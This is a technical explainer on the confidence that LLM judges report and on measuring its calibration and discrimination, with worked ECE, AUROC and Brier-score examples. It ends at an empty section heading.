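# Confidence stated by single LLM judges, and calibration error for ensembles of judges

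## What an LLM judge is and what its confidence refers to

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a piece of text or chooses the better of two, usually text written by another language model. Given the text and an instruction, it returns a verdict, such as "yes", "no", "A" or "B". Many developers also ask it for a number that expresses how sure it is of the verdict. Researchers disagree about how far to trust this confidence, partly because papers use the word "confidence" for different quantities.

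Two examples cover most of what judges do. In the first, a news article reports that a city council approved a budget of $4 million, but a machine-written summary gives the figure as $14 million. A developer gives the judge both texts and asks whether the source supports everything in the summary, and the correct verdict is "no". In the second, two chatbots have answered a user's question about how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the judge must pick the better answer, "A" or "B". Some pairwise prompts also allow a tie. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows one only when the two responses are "truly indistinguishable".

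*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the practical tradeoffs between grading answers individually and comparing them in pairs. Comparison gives the judge another answer to measure each one against, and the verdicts agree better with people's. But judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so developers often run each pair in both orders. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Grading 100 answers takes 100 grades, while comparing every pair once takes 4,950 comparisons.

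Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats human graders as the gold standard but lists them as expensive and slow. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that human experts would need about $81,981 and 100 days to repeat its checks of judge consistency. Ordinary code is fast and cheap, but it rejects valid answers that do not match the pattern its author expected. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in older automatic metrics. BLEU, for instance, counts word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, but an open question often has no single text to match. A language model can follow a written rubric and move to a new task when the rubric changes. Li and colleagues paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6, the most expensive judge they tried.

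According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), LLM judges now score benchmarks, classify content in live products and stand in for human judgment when developers train new models. Developers usually check a judge against examples labelled by experts, and deploy it if its verdicts match the labels often enough. The resulting accuracy is an average. If it is 85%, the judge is wrong on about one item in seven, but the developer can't tell from the average which items those are.

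### Verdicts and the labels that check them

A verdict is right or wrong only relative to a reference label, the answer a researcher checks it against. Some reference labels are objective facts. For example, JudgeBench, a widely used test set, contains pairs of responses to mathematics, coding, reasoning or knowledge questions in which one response is correct and the other is subtly incorrect. Other labels record what people preferred. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) separate about 12,700 correctness pairs from 10,200 preference pairs, because low confidence signals a probable error on a correctness question but may reflect reasonable disagreement between people on a preference question.

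People's preferences differ a great deal. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons, each annotated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. Even among the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. When the groups disagree, a verdict of "A" is right by one set of labels and wrong by the other, so a confidence of 90% has no definite meaning unless we specify whose preference the judge is predicting. Without prompting, judges do not seem to adjust for such disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they pick a winner about as often when annotators are divided as when they agree.

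The summary example falls between the two kinds of label. Whether an article gives a figure of $4 million is a fact, but the labels in SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written summaries, are expert ratings on a five-point scale. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) converts these ratings to yes-or-no labels by counting a summary as consistent with its source if it is rated 4.3 or above. With a different cut-off, some verdicts that count as right would count as wrong. The raters also agree more on some questions than on others. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports agreement of 0.80 for consistency with the source, 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

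Sometimes no person has checked the reference label. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers, of which 61 (91%) used an automated judge (a language model or some simpler metric) to decide what counted as correct. Only 14 of those 61 checked that judge against human judgments. When the reference label comes from an automated judge, a study of confidence is measuring agreement with another fallible grader.

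### Three sources of a confidence number

The simplest way to get a number is to ask for one. Hsiao's prompt for checking a claim against a source ends by requesting two lines, an answer of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100. For the council summary the output might be:

> Answer: False
> Confidence: 90

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or self-reported confidence, comes from a single pass, meaning one call to one judge that returns both the verdict and any confidence. Hsiao's prompt defines each range of the confidence scale: 95 to 100 is for trivially obvious answers, 45 to 54 is for mixed evidence, and below 25 means the judge should consider switching to the opposite answer.

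A second number lies one step behind the text. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At the point where the verdict belongs, a developer with access to those probabilities can read off how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probability of all the tokens that spell each verdict and normalise:

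p(YES) = (total probability of the YES tokens) / (total for YES + total for NO)

Suppose "Yes" and "yes" together have a probability of 0.06, "No" and "no" together have 0.84, and irrelevant tokens have the remaining 0.10. Then p(YES) = 0.06 / 0.90, or about 0.07, and the token-probability confidence in the verdict "no" is about 0.93. The pairwise version works the same way with "A" and "B". This method also takes a single pass, but some companies don't give customers access to token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and that access for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 depends on the configuration.

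The third source is agreement among several judgments. An ensemble is any set of judgments that someone combines, and its vote share is the fraction that agree with the majority. There are two ways to collect the votes:

- Repeated sampling puts the same question to the same judge several times, with some randomness switched on. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, make ten calls and take the majority verdict. If nine of the ten calls return "no" for the council summary, the verdict is "no" with a confidence of 90%.
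- A panel puts the question to several different judge models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies a panel of nine. If seven of them return "no", the vote share is 7/9, or 78%.

Repeated sampling looks similar to polling a panel of models, but it measures how consistently one model reaches the same verdict. If that model misreads the article in the same way each time, the wrong verdict gets ten votes out of ten. A panel can expose the mistake if the other models do not share it. Both methods require more model calls than a single pass. Ten samples take ten calls, and Radharapu and colleagues, who tried between 5 and 30 samples, also settled on ten.

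In these examples the judge stated 90%, the token probabilities gave 93%, and the votes gave 90% or 78%. These figures could have differed more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches it poorly, or the reverse. Any result about "LLM confidence" should therefore be reported with the signal used to measure it.

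### Two quantities that papers call confidence

A second ambiguity causes more obvious mistakes. Confidence can mean the probability that the verdict is right, or the probability that the judged claim, such as "the source supports this summary", is true. These probabilities are equal when the verdict is "yes" and add up to one when it is "no".

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, convert the confidence in a verdict, c, into the probability that the claim is true, s. If the verdict is "yes", s = c, and if it is "no", s = 1 − c. For example, a "no" at 90% confidence means a 10% probability that the source supports the summary.

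| Verdict | Confidence in the verdict (c) | Probability that the claim is true (s) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 90% | 90% |
| yes | 55% | 55% |
| no | 55% | 45% |
| no | 90% | 10% |

A developer who skips the conversion and keeps every summary with a score above 80% will keep the ones the judge rejected most firmly. Converting s back to confidence in the verdict gives the larger of s and 1 − s, which is high for a firm "no" as well as a firm "yes".

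The conversion assumes two possible verdicts. If a pairwise judge may also declare a tie, "A" at 80% leaves 20% to split between "B" and the tie, and the formula doesn't specify how. The conversion also turns a "no" at 30% into a 70% probability that the claim is true, which contradicts the verdict. Such outputs were rare in Sun and colleagues' data, where the stated confidence was at least 50% in more than 97% of cases.

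What counts as an error also depends on which meaning of confidence is used. Gulati and Wunder rank answers by p(YES), the probability that the answer under review is correct, hoping to catch wrong answers. Qi and colleagues want to catch wrong verdicts. If a judge correctly rejects a wrong answer with high confidence, it has succeeded by either standard, but p(YES) is near zero while its confidence in the verdict is near one.

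For the probability that the verdict is right, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, offer an exact definition under the name judgment reliability:

R(x) = P(Y* = ŷ(x) | X = x)

Here x is the item, ŷ(x) is the judge's verdict on it, and Y* is the reference label. R(x) is the chance that the verdict matches the label, given the item. They stress that this is not the probability the model assigns to its verdict, because a model can assign high probability to a verdict that differs from the reference label. Each of the three sources supplies an estimate of R(x). Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is one test of such an estimate. Below, unqualified "confidence" means an estimate of the chance that the verdict is right.

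### What the number decides

The most common use of a judge's confidence is to accept verdicts above some threshold automatically and send the rest to a person or to a stronger, more expensive judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes an early version of this for LLM judges, with a guarantee on how often the accepted verdicts agree with people. Li and colleagues tested the idea with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. On 1,610 pairs, their system sent the 31% on which JEV was least confident to GPT-6 and accepted JEV's verdicts on the rest. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

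With people as the second stage the gain can be larger. On one rubric that checks details of job postings, the judge of Qi and colleagues was right 83.7% of the time. Flagging 22.9% of its verdicts for human review caught 87.7% of the errors and left the unflagged verdicts 97.1% accurate. (Their score comes from the judge's written reasoning, not from a number it states, and they report it at the best cut-off, so a new batch would probably do somewhat worse.)

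The other main use of a judge's confidence is in training. When a judge's verdicts serve as labels for training another model, a developer can give a label with 55% confidence less weight than one with 95%. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this keeps the model from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes through noisy labels. Xu and colleagues reverse the weighting when they retrain the judge itself on verified labels, correcting the least reliable of its wrong verdicts most strongly.

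If the stated confidence is wrong, each of these uses can fail without anyone noticing. When a system accepts 10,000 verdicts because each carries 95% confidence, the developer expects 500 errors. If the true accuracy is 80%, there are 2,000, and nobody is checking them. Gulati and Wunder note that a wrong answer with a high score bypasses review and reaches the user. Even strong judges make errors with high confidence. In tests by Li and colleagues, between 25% and 41% of GPT-6's errors on preference pairs carried a confidence of 90% or more, compared with 12% to 21% of JEV's.

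Gulati and Wunder also give a formula for the error rate among the answers nobody reviewed. If a fraction π of all answers is wrong, and reviewers check a fraction b of the answers and catch a fraction r of the errors, that rate is π(1 − r)/(1 − b). If 10% of the answers are wrong and reviewers have time to check 5% of all answers, a score that selects answers no better than chance gives an r of 5%, and 10% of the unreviewed answers are still wrong. A score that puts a fifth of the errors in front of the reviewers lowers the rate to 8.4%. A perfect score would select only wrong answers for review and lower it to 5.3%.

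Stated confidence that is too low also causes harm, though the harm is more visible, because people spend time confirming verdicts that were right. In data filtering, both errors can happen at once. Tian and colleagues describe filters that keep flawed examples because the judge was too confident in them and discard good ones, which makes the model trained on the filtered data worse.

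## Calibration, discrimination and the calculation of ECE

To find out whether a judge's confidence is too high or too low, a researcher needs many verdicts and, for each one, the stated confidence and whether the verdict matched the reference label. A single wrong verdict at 90% confidence doesn't show that the confidence was too high, because one in ten such verdicts should be wrong.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence it uses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state this condition for classifiers in general. For a judge it reads:

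P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the accuracy among verdicts with confidence c. Of 100 verdicts at 0.8, about 80 should be right. The condition applies to groups of verdicts, and it can hold even when the confidence values don't help tell right verdicts from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

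Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong prediction drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

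AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while calibration depends on their values. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to grade students' answers and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They converted a rating r to (r − 1)/9, which turns a 9 into 0.89 and a 5 into 0.44. Dividing by ten instead would have given 0.90 and 0.50, changing the measured calibration but not the AUROC.

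### ECE for 200 verdicts

Suppose a judge has checked 200 summaries against their sources and has used only three levels of confidence. Call it Judge 1.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts behind each:

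ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The letter b stands for a group of verdicts with similar confidence, usually called a bin. N is the total number of verdicts and n_b the number in bin b, so n_b/N is the bin's share of the total. acc(b) is the fraction of the bin's verdicts that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The upright bars drop the minus sign from a negative difference, and Σ means "add up over all bins". For Judge 1:

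ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.125

So Judge 1's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average. Subtracting its overall accuracy (153 of 200, or 0.765) from its average confidence (0.89) gives the same figure because the judge is overconfident at all three levels. If it were overconfident at one level and underconfident at another, the two errors would offset each other in the subtraction, but ECE would count both.

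When a judge states only three distinct confidence values, each value gets its own bin. With many values, the researcher has to group them into ranges, most often ten of equal width, and the ECE depends somewhat on that choice.

A reliability diagram plots the same data, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated judge has all its points on the diagonal. Judge 1 has points at (0.95, 0.80), (0.85, 0.75) and (0.65, 0.60), all below the diagonal, which means it is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean that the judge is right more often than its confidence suggests. The diagram therefore shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not.

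The diagram also shows whether accuracy rises with confidence. Judge 1's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points while its confidence rises by 30. If the points lay in a flat row, its verdicts at 0.95 would be no more accurate than those at 0.65. However, Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents. Judge 1's lowest point represents 20 verdicts and its highest represents 120, but the two look alike. For this reason, researchers have traditionally printed a histogram of the forecasts alongside the diagram, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

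### Where the formula comes from

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced ECE for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, but researchers usually cite a later paper by the same three people, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). Both papers sort the predictions into ten bins and compare the average predicted probability of a "yes" in each bin with the fraction of cases where the answer was "yes". Guo and colleagues instead compared the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose with the fraction of those answers that were right. Studies of judges mostly use this second version, as does the formula above.

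The two versions can give different ECEs for the same verdicts. Suppose a judge answers "yes" 100 times at 90% confidence and is right 80 times, then answers "no" 100 times at 90% confidence and is right every time. The 2017 version puts all 200 verdicts in one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 180/200, also 0.90, so ECE is zero. The original version bins by the probability that the claim is true, which is 0.90 for each "yes" and 0.10 for each "no". The claims at 0.90 were true 80% of the time and those at 0.10 were never true, so both bins have a gap of 0.10 and ECE is 0.10. The judge is overconfident in its "yes" verdicts and underconfident in its "no" verdicts, and these errors cancel out in the 2017 version because it puts them in the same bin.

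Guo and colleagues also made miscalibration an active research topic in machine learning. They compared two image classifiers and found that the more accurate one was less well calibrated. The 110-layer network was more accurate than a small, older 5-layer design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

### A perfect ECE from one repeated number

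Calculating Judge 1's AUROC means comparing each of its 153 right verdicts with each of its 47 wrong ones, which makes 153 × 47 = 7,191 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 2,568 pairs and the lower confidence in 1,548. The other 3,075 are ties.

AUROC = (2,568 + 3,075/2) / 7,191 ≈ 0.57

That is slightly better than a coin flip. Ties make up 43% of the pairs, as tends to happen when a judge uses few distinct values, so the result depends on how ties are counted. A formula that counted only outright wins would give 0.36 for the same verdicts.

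Replacing Judge 1's stated confidence with its overall accuracy, 0.765, for all 200 verdicts reduces ECE from 0.125 to zero, because every verdict falls in a single bin whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.765. It also reduces AUROC to 0.5, because every pair of verdicts is now tied. The confidence is perfectly calibrated by the standard measure, but it can no longer help anyone decide which summaries to check.

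A developer with some labelled examples could produce this constant-confidence judge without asking a model for its confidence. A low ECE alone therefore does not show that confidence carries information about individual verdicts. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ECE can be zero while discrimination is at chance level, and therefore reports both measures. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) adds that a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency is the only one that can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination.

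Real models can approach this state when developers train them to be calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers and a penalty for misplaced confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. On two test sets of very different difficulty, its accuracy differed by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%.

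A test set can similarly make a judge look better calibrated than it is. Radharapu and colleagues measured the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuned from Llama, on two collections of response pairs. Its ECE was 0.263 on the difficult JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench, where judges are right much more often. They attribute such results to the higher accuracy on RewardBench, since a judge that is habitually very confident looks well calibrated on a test where it is nearly always right.

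### A poor ECE with a useful ranking

The opposite combination can occur too. Judge 2 also checked 200 summaries and was right on 153 of them, but its confidence never drops below 0.90.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Judge 2's ECE is 0.19, which is worse than Judge 1's, but its AUROC is 0.79, which is far better. Its verdicts at 0.90 are no better than chance, and a developer who knows this can use the stated confidence to choose which verdicts to review. Reviewers with time for 50 verdicts can find 25 of the 47 errors by checking the 50 at 0.90. With Judge 1, they would check the 20 at 0.65 and 30 of those at 0.85, and find about 15 or 16 errors. The constant-confidence judge gives every verdict the same confidence, so they would have to pick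 50 at random and would find about 12.

Judge 2's numbers are also easy to correct. A developer can use labelled examples to fit a map that replaces 0.99 with 0.95, 0.95 with 0.66, and 0.90 with 0.50. This reduces ECE to zero on these 200 verdicts and leaves AUROC at 0.79, because the order has not changed. Some error would remain on new verdicts, since the accuracies are estimated from a sample. A map would help Judge 1 less, because its levels differ less in accuracy, and would not help the constant-confidence judge at all, because it has only one level.

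In an extreme case, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used simulated data to produce a classifier that was 99% accurate and had an AUROC of 1.00, but had an ECE of 0.14. Two kinds of fitted map reduced ECE to 0.00 when rounded, and AUROC stayed at 1.00. A third kind, which can only fit an S-shaped curve, gave an ECE of 0.15, so the correction depends on choosing a suitable map. Language models can show the same pattern. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports several model families whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but whose ECE was high.

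With actual graders, the choice of measure can decide which method wins. In the experiments of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the larger models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than their token probabilities on all three sets of student answers. On two of the three, the token probabilities had the higher AUROC:

| Student answers | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
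|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry) | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.612 | 0.644 |
| SciEntsBank (science) | 0.121 | 0.215 | 0.639 | 0.657 |
| Beetle (electronics) | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.635 | 0.618 |

The differences in AUROC are too small for me to choose a method based on them. But the large differences in ECE are not evidence that stated confidence is better at finding wrong grades. AUROC is more relevant than ECE for a school that plans to send the least certain grades to a teacher and has labelled examples for fitting a calibration map.

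### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each verdict and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right verdict gives a squared difference of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one gives 0.95² = 0.9025.

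The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning a judge gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Suppose a verdict has an 80% chance of being right. Stating 0.80 gives an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while stating 0.95 gives 0.1825. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, favors the Brier score and another strictly proper score over ECE for comparing panels of judges, partly because neither needs bins.

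The score splits into parts that correspond to the ideas above. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, credits the split to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Take all the verdicts at one confidence level c, and let a be their accuracy. A fraction a of them cost (c − 1)² each and the rest cost c² each, so the average penalty is:

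a(c − 1)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the penalty the judge would still receive if it had stated a confidence of exactly a. For the verdict at 0.95 with an 80% chance of being right, the two terms are 0.0225 and 0.16.

Next, average over all levels. Let w be each level's share of the verdicts and ā the overall accuracy. The average of a(1 − a) equals ā(1 − ā) minus the spread of the accuracies around ā, which gives:

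Brier = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first sum measures miscalibration. Forecasters call it "reliability", which is confusing because lower values are better. The second sum, the resolution, is subtracted because it improves the score. It is large when some confidence levels have much higher accuracy than others. The last term, the outcome uncertainty, depends only on how often the judge is right. The decomposition is exact here because each distinct confidence value has its own bin.

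For Judge 1, the miscalibration is 0.60 × 0.15² + 0.30 × 0.10² + 0.10 × 0.05² = 0.0168. The resolution is 0.60 × 0.035² + 0.30 × 0.015² + 0.10 × 0.165² = 0.0035. The outcome uncertainty is 0.765 × 0.235 = 0.1798. Miscalibration minus resolution plus outcome uncertainty is 0.0168 − 0.0035 + 0.1798 = 0.193.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
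| Judge 1, as stated | 0.125 | 0.57 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.193 |
| Judge 1, after a fitted map | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.176 |
| Constant 0.765 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Judge 2, as stated | 0.193 | 0.79 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.204 |
| Judge 2, after a fitted map | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.142 |

Both judges' stated confidence has a worse Brier score than the constant forecast. Siegert gives the general rule that a forecast beats the constant only if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. In his example, a forecaster gives the exact probability at five of its six levels but gives 1 when the true chance is 0.55, and this one error makes it score worse than a constant forecast of 0.30. So a poor Brier score doesn't prove that confidence is uninformative either. Judge 2's stated confidence has the worst score in the table, but its score is the best after the map is applied.

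The outcome uncertainty also makes it risky to compare Brier scores between judges of different accuracy. A judge that is right 95% of the time would score 0.0475 by stating a confidence of 0.95 for every verdict. That is far better than any score in the table, yet its confidence would not help identify which verdicts were wrong.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) examines small Qwen2.5 models answering factual and mathematical questions, so its results concern answers rather than verdicts. On 842 questions, the models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the models' overall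 accuracy of 28%, much as the constant-confidence judge does.

From here on, confidence "carries information" if accuracy differs between confidence levels, or equivalently if resolution is above zero. Accuracy here means the accuracy a very large sample would show, since chance alone can make small groups of verdicts differ. If accuracy is the same at every level, AUROC is exactly 0.5, so any other true value of AUROC means that confidence carries some information. But AUROC can also be 0.5 when confidence carries information, because accuracy could rise and then fall as confidence increases. In another of the simulations by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, a classifier's raw scores had an AUROC of 0.50 even though they carried information, and replacing each score with the frequency observed in its bin raised the AUROC to 0.84.

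If a judge's stated confidence perfectly separated right from wrong verdicts, its resolution would equal the outcome uncertainty, which is 0.180 for both judges. Judge 1's resolution is 2% of this maximum and Judge 2's is 21%.

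## Where ECE misleads when it is applied to judges

The worked examples above used invented judges with a few confidence values and treated each observed accuracy as exact. Studies of real judges usually have a few hundred labelled items, different confidence values grouped into the same bin, and labels that some people would dispute. Any of these can change ECE by more than the differences papers report between judges.

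### Bins and their edges

ECE is usually computed with bins of equal width. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that fifteen bins is the most popular choice in machine learning. Radharapu and colleagues used ten for judges. If a judge rarely states a confidence below 80%, nearly all its verdicts fall in the top two or three bins. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of verdicts, so they are narrower where the stated confidences cluster. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two kinds of bin on simulated data that resembled the output of ten image classifiers and for which they could calculate the true calibration error. Equal-mass bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true error.

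When a judge repeats the same few confidence values, the ECE from equal-mass bins can depend on how the software breaks ties. Judge 1 gave 120 of its 200 verdicts a confidence of 0.95, and ten equal-mass bins would split those 120 among six bins of 20. If the software kept ties in file order and the file listed the right verdicts first, four of the six bins would have an accuracy of 100% and one would have an accuracy of zero. The average gap for these verdicts would then be 0.22 instead of 0.15. Giving each distinct value its own bin, as before, avoids the problem.

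Tian and colleagues report both ordinary ECE and an adaptive version, whose bin boundaries depend on the data, for 14 judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. The two versions never differ by more than 1.2 percentage points for any judge, but they rank the two best-calibrated judges in opposite order. The first judge's ECE is 11.8% with fixed bins and 12.2% with adaptive bins, while the second's is 12.1% and 11.4%.

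Vote shares raise a further problem because they tend to fall exactly on bin edges. Five votes on a yes-or-no question can only give a majority share of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and all three are edges of ten equal bins. These values stay in separate bins whichever way the software assigns edge values. With ten votes, 0.9 is also possible, and the assignment can change which values share a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) defines bins that include their upper edge, which keeps 0.9 and 1.0 apart, but if bins include their lower edge, both values go into the top bin.

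ECE can hide miscalibration when one bin combines different vote shares. Suppose 100 verdicts are unanimous and 96 of them are right, while another 50 have nine votes out of ten and 47 of those are right. The unanimous verdicts are overconfident by 0.04 and the others are underconfident by 0.04. ECE is 0.040 if the two groups are in separate bins, but only 0.013 if they share a bin, because the errors partly cancel. With weighted votes, binning can instead separate verdicts with nearly equal confidence, such as 0.79 and 0.81 when there is a bin edge at 0.80.

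Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, grouping different confidence values can hide calibration error but never add to it. For one recalibrated image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. Narrower bins contain fewer verdicts, though, so their accuracies are noisier. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) argue in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that no binned measure can avoid this tradeoff, and that analysts who are free to choose the bins can fudge the result, deliberately or not.

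### The noise floor

A perfectly calibrated judge almost always has an ECE above zero. In a bin of 35 verdicts at 80% confidence, the judge should get 28 right, but 26 or 30 would be normal. ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so these chance deviations add up instead of canceling out.

The size of the effect follows from two standard facts. If the true accuracy in a bin is p, the observed accuracy of n_b verdicts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). And the average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts gives the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated judge:

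floor ≈ Σ (n_b/N) · √(2p(1 − p)/(π·n_b))

With k equally filled bins, n_b is N/k and the formula becomes √(2p(1 − p)k/(πN)). For 350 items at 80% accuracy, the floor is about 0.017 × √k, which is 0.03 for three bins and 0.05 for ten. This assumes 80% accuracy in every bin, and the floor is a little lower if the bins' accuracies vary around 80%. Lowering the ten-bin floor to 0.01 would require about 10,000 items.

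Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar figure by simulation. They measured how often a test based on ECE detected a miscalibrated model when the test was set to wrongly flag 5% of calibrated ones. With fewer than 500 samples, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. Their simulated confidence values were spread evenly over the whole scale, so the exact thresholds would differ for a judge whose stated confidence stays near the top.

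Chance also affects comparisons between judges that are clearly miscalibrated. When a judge is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the ECE is at least as uncertain as the accuracy. With 350 items and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. Comparing two judges on the same items helps, because they tend to get the same items wrong. But if one judge is right and the other wrong on 10% of the items, the difference between their ECEs still has a margin of about 3.3 points. The two best ensembles in Tian and colleagues' study of different ways to combine judges have ECEs of 6.4% and 8.2%, a difference of only 1.8 points.

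Researchers usually estimate such a margin from the data with the bootstrap. They draw 350 items at random from the 350, allowing repeats, recalculate ECE, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two judges, they use the same draws for both and take the difference in ECE each time. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the items are independent. MT-Bench, for example, contains 709 human-judged comparisons of answers to only 80 questions, so a researcher should draw whole questions, keeping each question's comparisons together. The bootstrap also doesn't remove the noise floor, and resampling adds some noise, so the interval is too high for a well-calibrated judge.

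Bias-corrected estimators subtract an estimate of the floor. For squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting that subtracts a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where a is the bin's observed accuracy. This reduces Judge 1's miscalibration term from 0.0168 to 0.0137. The corrected figure can be negative when a judge is close to calibrated, which is awkward to report.

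ECE itself has no such simple formula. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new accuracies for each bin around the observed ones and subtract the average rise in ECE from the original ECE. Judge 1's ECE falls only from 0.125 to 0.120, because most of its gaps are too large to be due to chance. The correction matters more for a perfectly calibrated judge, but it removes only about 40% of the floor, for example lowering 0.054 to 0.032, because the simulation starts from accuracies that are already off by chance.

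Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It had less bias than the standard ECE, and across ten image classifiers it identified the best recalibration method seven times, while the standard ECE did so three times. However, it assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. That may be reasonable for image classifiers, but whether it holds for a judge's stated confidence is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

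### Vote shares from a few samples

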